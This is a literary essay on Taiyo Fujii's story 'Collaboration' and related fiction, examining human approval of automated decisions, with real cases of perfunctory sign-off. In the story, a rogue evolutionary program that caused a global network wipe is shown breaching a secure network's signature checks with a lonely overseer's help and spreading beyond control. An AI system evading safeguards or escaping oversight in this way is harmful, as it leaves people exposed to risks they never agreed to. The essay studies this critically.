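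Ken Liu's "In the Loop" is about the people who write such software. Author Wars' *In the Loop* traces the story to a 2014 anthology of military science fiction. Its heroine has seen what piloting drones did to her father, and she helps to build drones that need no pilot. Schotland, in *Out of the Loop*, reads the story as a warning that civilians will die if machines make the final choice of target without human oversight. The story is also a good illustration of how remote killing can harm the killer, because the work ruined her father even though he was never in physical danger.

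Watts and Liu both write about a powerful army's drones and what their designers owe the people below. Fujii gives the other side autonomous drones too, and one of them flies to an office window in Shanghai. Better software in the Bingfeng would not have helped the people in that office, because the programmers who might have saved them worked for ETIS.

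## Automation and human sign-off in the other four stories

"Collaboration", the first story in the collection, is about a law that requires a person to approve what a machine proposes. The story has no weapons in it, but this is also the safeguard people most often suggest for armed drones. The story takes place in Tokyo in December 2037, and its narrator is Minami Takasawa, a programmer in his forties who works in a company's security department.

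Twenty years earlier, search engines went wrong, wiped every computer and phone they could reach, and took over so much bandwidth that nobody could use the internet. People call this the Lockout. No one knows why it happened, but Takasawa has heard it blamed on a government plot to force everyone onto a closed network, cyberterrorism, or a data-recovery program that became self-aware and rebelled.

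TrueNet is the network people built afterwards. Almost any machine could connect to almost any other on the old internet, but a service on TrueNet first has to prove its identity with a quantum digital signature, which old servers supposedly can't produce. The SF Encyclopedia calls the network "heavily policed". With a warrant, the police in the story can listen to private conversations and defeat Anonymous Cape, free software that makes everyone in the street look grey and faceless to its users, and makes its users look grey and faceless to everyone else.

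### Approval at a glance

Many of Japan's old internet servers are still running. The abandoned programs on them, which Takasawa's colleagues call zombies, still send emails to dead addresses and show adverts no one will see. When a zombie tries to reach the company's network, the firewall blocks it and records the attempt. The TrueNet Security Act requires a person to approve each zombie for shutdown. The company's mail program then sends a form letter asking the server's administrator to delete the zombie.

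In the Lightspeed translation, Takasawa says most companies have workers tick items on a printed list. His employer instead uses sensors in his contact lenses, the office cameras and even the furniture to track what he is looking at. The list scrolls only while he reads it, and the zombies turn green as he goes.

This is harder to cheat than a printed list, which a bored worker could tick from top to bottom without reading, and the younger staff complain about it for that reason. But the sensors can only show that his eyes rested on a line. They can't show whether he knows what the program does or who might still need it, and he can learn very little about either from an address on a list. He also thinks the job is pointless, because no zombie could get past the signatures.

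Fujii shows the system's weakness through one entry on that night's list of more than 300. Number 302 is SocialPay, a payment service that Takasawa created as his graduation project and ran for a few hundred users until the Lockout. He goes past it without noticing and recognises it only when the letters are ready to send and he is idly scrolling through the list again. By then, the system has already counted his glance as approval to shut the service down.

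Sign-off can be just as empty in real life. In 2010 Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of the American lender GMAC Mortgage, became notorious after he testified that he signed about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month, mostly without checking the facts in them. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that intelligence officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person that a program called Lavender had marked as a target, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli army disputed this and said that its analysts had to examine each target independently.

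The rest of the plot makes it less clear that Takasawa should have paid more attention. Once he recognises SocialPay, he takes it off the list and sends the other letters, and nobody asks him why. He is able to refuse, which some human overseers are not. He refuses out of nostalgia, because he wants to see the page again and would rather delete it himself. If he had stayed half asleep, the letter would have gone out and the trouble that follows might never have started.

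### Who changed the code

At home, Takasawa logs in to the old server and finds that SocialPay's page still loads, though its colours are wrong and its layout is crumbling. Someone has filled his code, written in the old web language PHP, with quantum algorithms that don't work there. He first suspects an expert vandal, because random damage would have broken the page completely.

Takasawa asks for help from Chen, a brilliant younger colleague from rural China who built the eye-tracking system and won a promotion out of the security department. Chen decodes the file within hours but won't say who changed it. He tells Takasawa to check the revision history and the test log from a particular internet café. A talkative man who calls himself Number Five is waiting there to help. He belongs to Anonymous, a group that still uses the old internet.

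The revision history shows that SocialPay has reached version 3.8 billion. When Takasawa repeats the command about five seconds later, the number has gone up by 1,500. Number Five points out that one new version every second since the Lockout would have produced only about 600 million. At the current rate of 300 versions a second, the whole count would take less than five months, so the editor has either become much faster over the years or started on SocialPay quite recently.

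Takasawa realises that no human could be doing this. The editor is a search engine's data-recovery program, which caused the Lockout and is still running. It uses an evolutionary algorithm, which makes many variants of a piece of code, tests them, keeps the best and makes new variants of those. It was also able to wipe so many kinds of device this way, because it could keep trying until something worked on each of them.

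The user log lists the editor under Takasawa's username, "TigersEye", with many connections from the internet address that appeared on his computer after the Lockout. Fujii doesn't name the company, but the address begins with 2001:4860, a block that belongs to Google. An investigator who looked only at the username would blame Takasawa for nearly four billion changes that he didn't make.

The test log repeats the same error, "server not found". The payment companies' servers that SocialPay used to contact no longer exist, and no change to the code can bring them back. The recovery program cannot detect this, so it keeps rewriting the code. Takasawa believes that the program is suffering. His only evidence is an error message and a rising number, but he has spent enough of his own life rearranging broken code to feel that he knows what it is going through.

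### The second approval

Takasawa decides to give the program a solvable problem. He replaces the dead addresses with those of payment services that work on TrueNet and writes a short script to redirect SocialPay to them. Number Five objects that connecting it to TrueNet would be illegal. Takasawa replies that servers from that era can't handle quantum encryption, so the connection will fail. Number Five asks what will happen if this one can, and Takasawa ignores him.

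SocialPay connects almost at once. The recovery program has already produced the quantum code it needed, somewhere in those billions of versions. The payments fail because the account details are nonsense, but the software that caused the Lockout has reached the network that replaced the internet.

Takasawa acts deliberately. He knows what the software is and what it did twenty years ago. He has as much time as he wants, and he can stop, as the man sitting behind him is begging him to do. He goes ahead partly because he is wrong about the server and partly because, as he admits, "maybe I just wanted SocialPay to win". Human approval works as a safeguard only if the human wants it to work. An officer who has spent weeks hunting one man may be the wrong person to approve a proposed strike, even if the officer knows everything about it.

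Takasawa also made a technical mistake. He trusted the signatures to keep out any old server, so he thought the nightly check was pointless. People often defend a weak check, whether human or technical, by saying that the other kind will catch what it misses. In this story both checks fail, and the human one fails partly because Takasawa trusted the technical one.

### What Takasawa chooses

The next morning Chen meets Takasawa outside a Starbucks, where the police arrest Number Five, mistaking him for Takasawa. Chen has arranged this, and expects the police to discover their mistake and release Number Five within a few months. The TrueNet Security Act ensures that every decision has a name beside it, but in this case the name is the wrong man's, and the only person who argued against the breach goes to jail for it.

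Chen turns out to be Number One, who runs the Anonymous network in Tokyo and is much older than his avatar. He grew up in a Chinese village whose people were held prisoner as a tourist attraction and allowed only the simplest technology. When the Lockout turned off the cameras and searchlights, he escaped by swimming. He wondered what had caused it, and found traces of the recovery program on abandoned servers in Shanghai. He then worked in one city after another, looking for a place where the program could develop. He now wants to combine it with TrueNet's enormous computing power, give it goals and let it evolve towards "astonishing intelligence".

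He says he chose Japan because its people always look to somebody else to make decisions, so they left tens of thousands of old servers running. The insult is sweeping, but it fits the shutdown procedure well. The firewall makes a list, a worker looks at it, a mail program sends a request, and the decision falls to an administrator who may have left years ago.

It is also a problem that Chen designed the eye-tracking, because he built the company's system for finding zombies while secretly trying to save them. When Takasawa contacted him at five in the morning, Chen answered instantly, with file-sharing already switched on. The system registers what holds a worker's attention, so Chen may already have known that Takasawa had spotted SocialPay, though Fujii never confirms this. The law makes the clerk look at every line but apparently doesn't require anyone to check what the engineer is doing.

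Takasawa could run after the police and tell them who he is. If he doesn't, his first job for Chen will be to get SocialPay fully working again, and he sees that this would teach the recovery program how to buy things. He wonders what would happen if the program got into the real economy, and then whether it is his job to care. He decides to help, so everyone else who uses TrueNet will share the risk of a second Lockout without having heard of it. The ending leaves open whether one happens.

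The story's two titles suggest different judgments of this choice. "Collaboration" is Chen's word for what humanity is about to begin with a new form of intelligence, while *Violation of the TrueNet Security Act* names the crime. Fujii's sympathies seem closer to the first. He told Lupo that he had added "a gritty flavor" but that he was also Minami, and that he had cheered for the coming world to be exciting. In the last lines, Takasawa happily looks forward to more friends on the internet who aren't human.

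But Fujii gives plenty of reasons to distrust that happiness, and he seems to share his narrator's excitement without trusting his judgement. Takasawa is lonely and resents being left behind, and Chen is the first person in years to make him feel useful. Takasawa has just been wrong about what the program could do, and is about to gamble more on it. Even he notices that Chen looks like a man "possessed by dreams of power".

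### The three untranslated stories

English-language critics have paid little attention to the other three stories, and the SF Encyclopedia doesn't discuss them. The venues where they first appeared give some idea of how their publisher presented them.

"The Second Civil War" (第二内戦) very probably came out a year before the collection, in *AIと人類は共存できるか?* ("Can AI and Humanity Coexist?"), a 2016 anthology that the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence edited for Hayakawa. If so, 2017 is only the reprint date. Unusually, the anthology paired its stories with essays by researchers, who could respond to the novelists. The story's title suggests more open violence than anything in "Collaboration".

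"Night of Endless Summer" (常夏の夜) appeared in Hayakawa's 2014 cyberpunk anthology *楽園追放 rewired*, alongside stories by William Gibson and Bruce Sterling. Cyberpunk is science fiction about computer networks and the people who live by their wits around them. Takasawa, with his faceless crowds and illegal connection, would fit the genre.

"The Orbital Ring" (軌道の環) is named after a real engineering proposal for a structure that would circle a planet, with cables hanging down to the surface so that lifts could carry people and cargo into space. In an interview five months before the collection came out, Fujii put a space elevator first among the projects he would like to see, while conceding that it might not work (Mamatas, 2017, *A Positive Future Prevails in Orbital Cloud*). He also planned a novel set in the weight at the far end of the elevator's cable, in which another intelligence contacts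 humanity.

### Fujii on technology and weapons

Fujii is optimistic about technology, partly for personal reasons. In Gizmodo's *Technology Will Save Our Future, According To Japanese SF Author Taiyo Fujii*, an interview from the year *Gene Mapper* came out in English, he describes the birth of his son, who was conceived through in vitro fertilisation. A scan showed that the baby was in the breech position, so he and his wife chose a Caesarean, and when she began to bleed, the surgeon stopped it. Fujii says that in the early 1970s he would have been childless, and in the 1980s a widower too. He grants that technology can kill people and destroy jobs, but expects it to make tomorrow better than today overall.

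Fujii told Mamatas that he dislikes "Sorcerer's Apprentice" plots, named after the tale of a young magician who enchants a broom to fetch water and can't stop it. In such stories, he said, things go wrong because the hero is too young, too poor or doesn't care enough. Real engineers work hard to stop accidents before they become critical.

Fujii wrote "Collaboration" several years earlier, and it is very close to the kind of story he was criticising. Like the broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", the recovery program has kept running, in its case for twenty years, and Takasawa shows it where to find more water. He is too old rather than too young, but he does ask whether it is his job to care. The story has no engineers who prevent accidents. Number Five might fill that role, but he isn't an engineer.

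Fujii told Lupo in 2015 that he wished to show how people "stand resolutely in a technology-flooded world". That quality is also hard to find in Takasawa, who drifts into most of what he does. He is resolute only about SocialPay, and perhaps Fujii meant that sort of stubbornness. Fujii said the story began when he found that his fingers still remembered an old password. Takasawa gets his skill back in the same way, by resting his hands on a dead laptop.

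By 2020 Fujii was more worried about what automation does to the people who check its results. In Amazing Stories' *SF Unbound Interviewed Taiyo Fujii on COVID-19*, he contrasts old and new ways of developing vaccines. In the old way, scientists learned discipline through long trial and error with living tissue. In the new way, a computer proposes candidates first and the laboratory staff only confirm its answers, so they lose both standing and responsibility. Fujii feared that their ethics would not carry over to the people running the simulations, who might need a generation to develop their own.

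His account is too gloomy about the laboratory, since a failed test can still end a vaccine's development however good it looked on a computer. An experiment is a much stronger check than Takasawa's glance because it can prove the machine wrong. But Fujii identifies a problem that paying closer attention wouldn't solve. People learn to judge work largely by doing it, so a profession that only approves what machines produce may eventually have nobody who can tell when the machines are wrong.

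He has said much less about weapons, at least in English. He told Gizmodo that he was writing a thriller about an atomic bomb attack during the 2020 Tokyo Olympics, and that he had begun *Man Kind*, a military novel about "a firearm trigger operator" in a near future ruled by just war theory. He didn't explain the job, but it sounds like supplying the human decision for a weapon that does everything else, which would be similar to Takasawa's night-shift work. The novel was serialized as *Man-kinds*, and Anime News Network (2022) reports that it shared that year's Seiun for the best long work. Fujii seems not to have discussed military AI itself in his English interviews up to 2026, though he may well have done so in Japanese.
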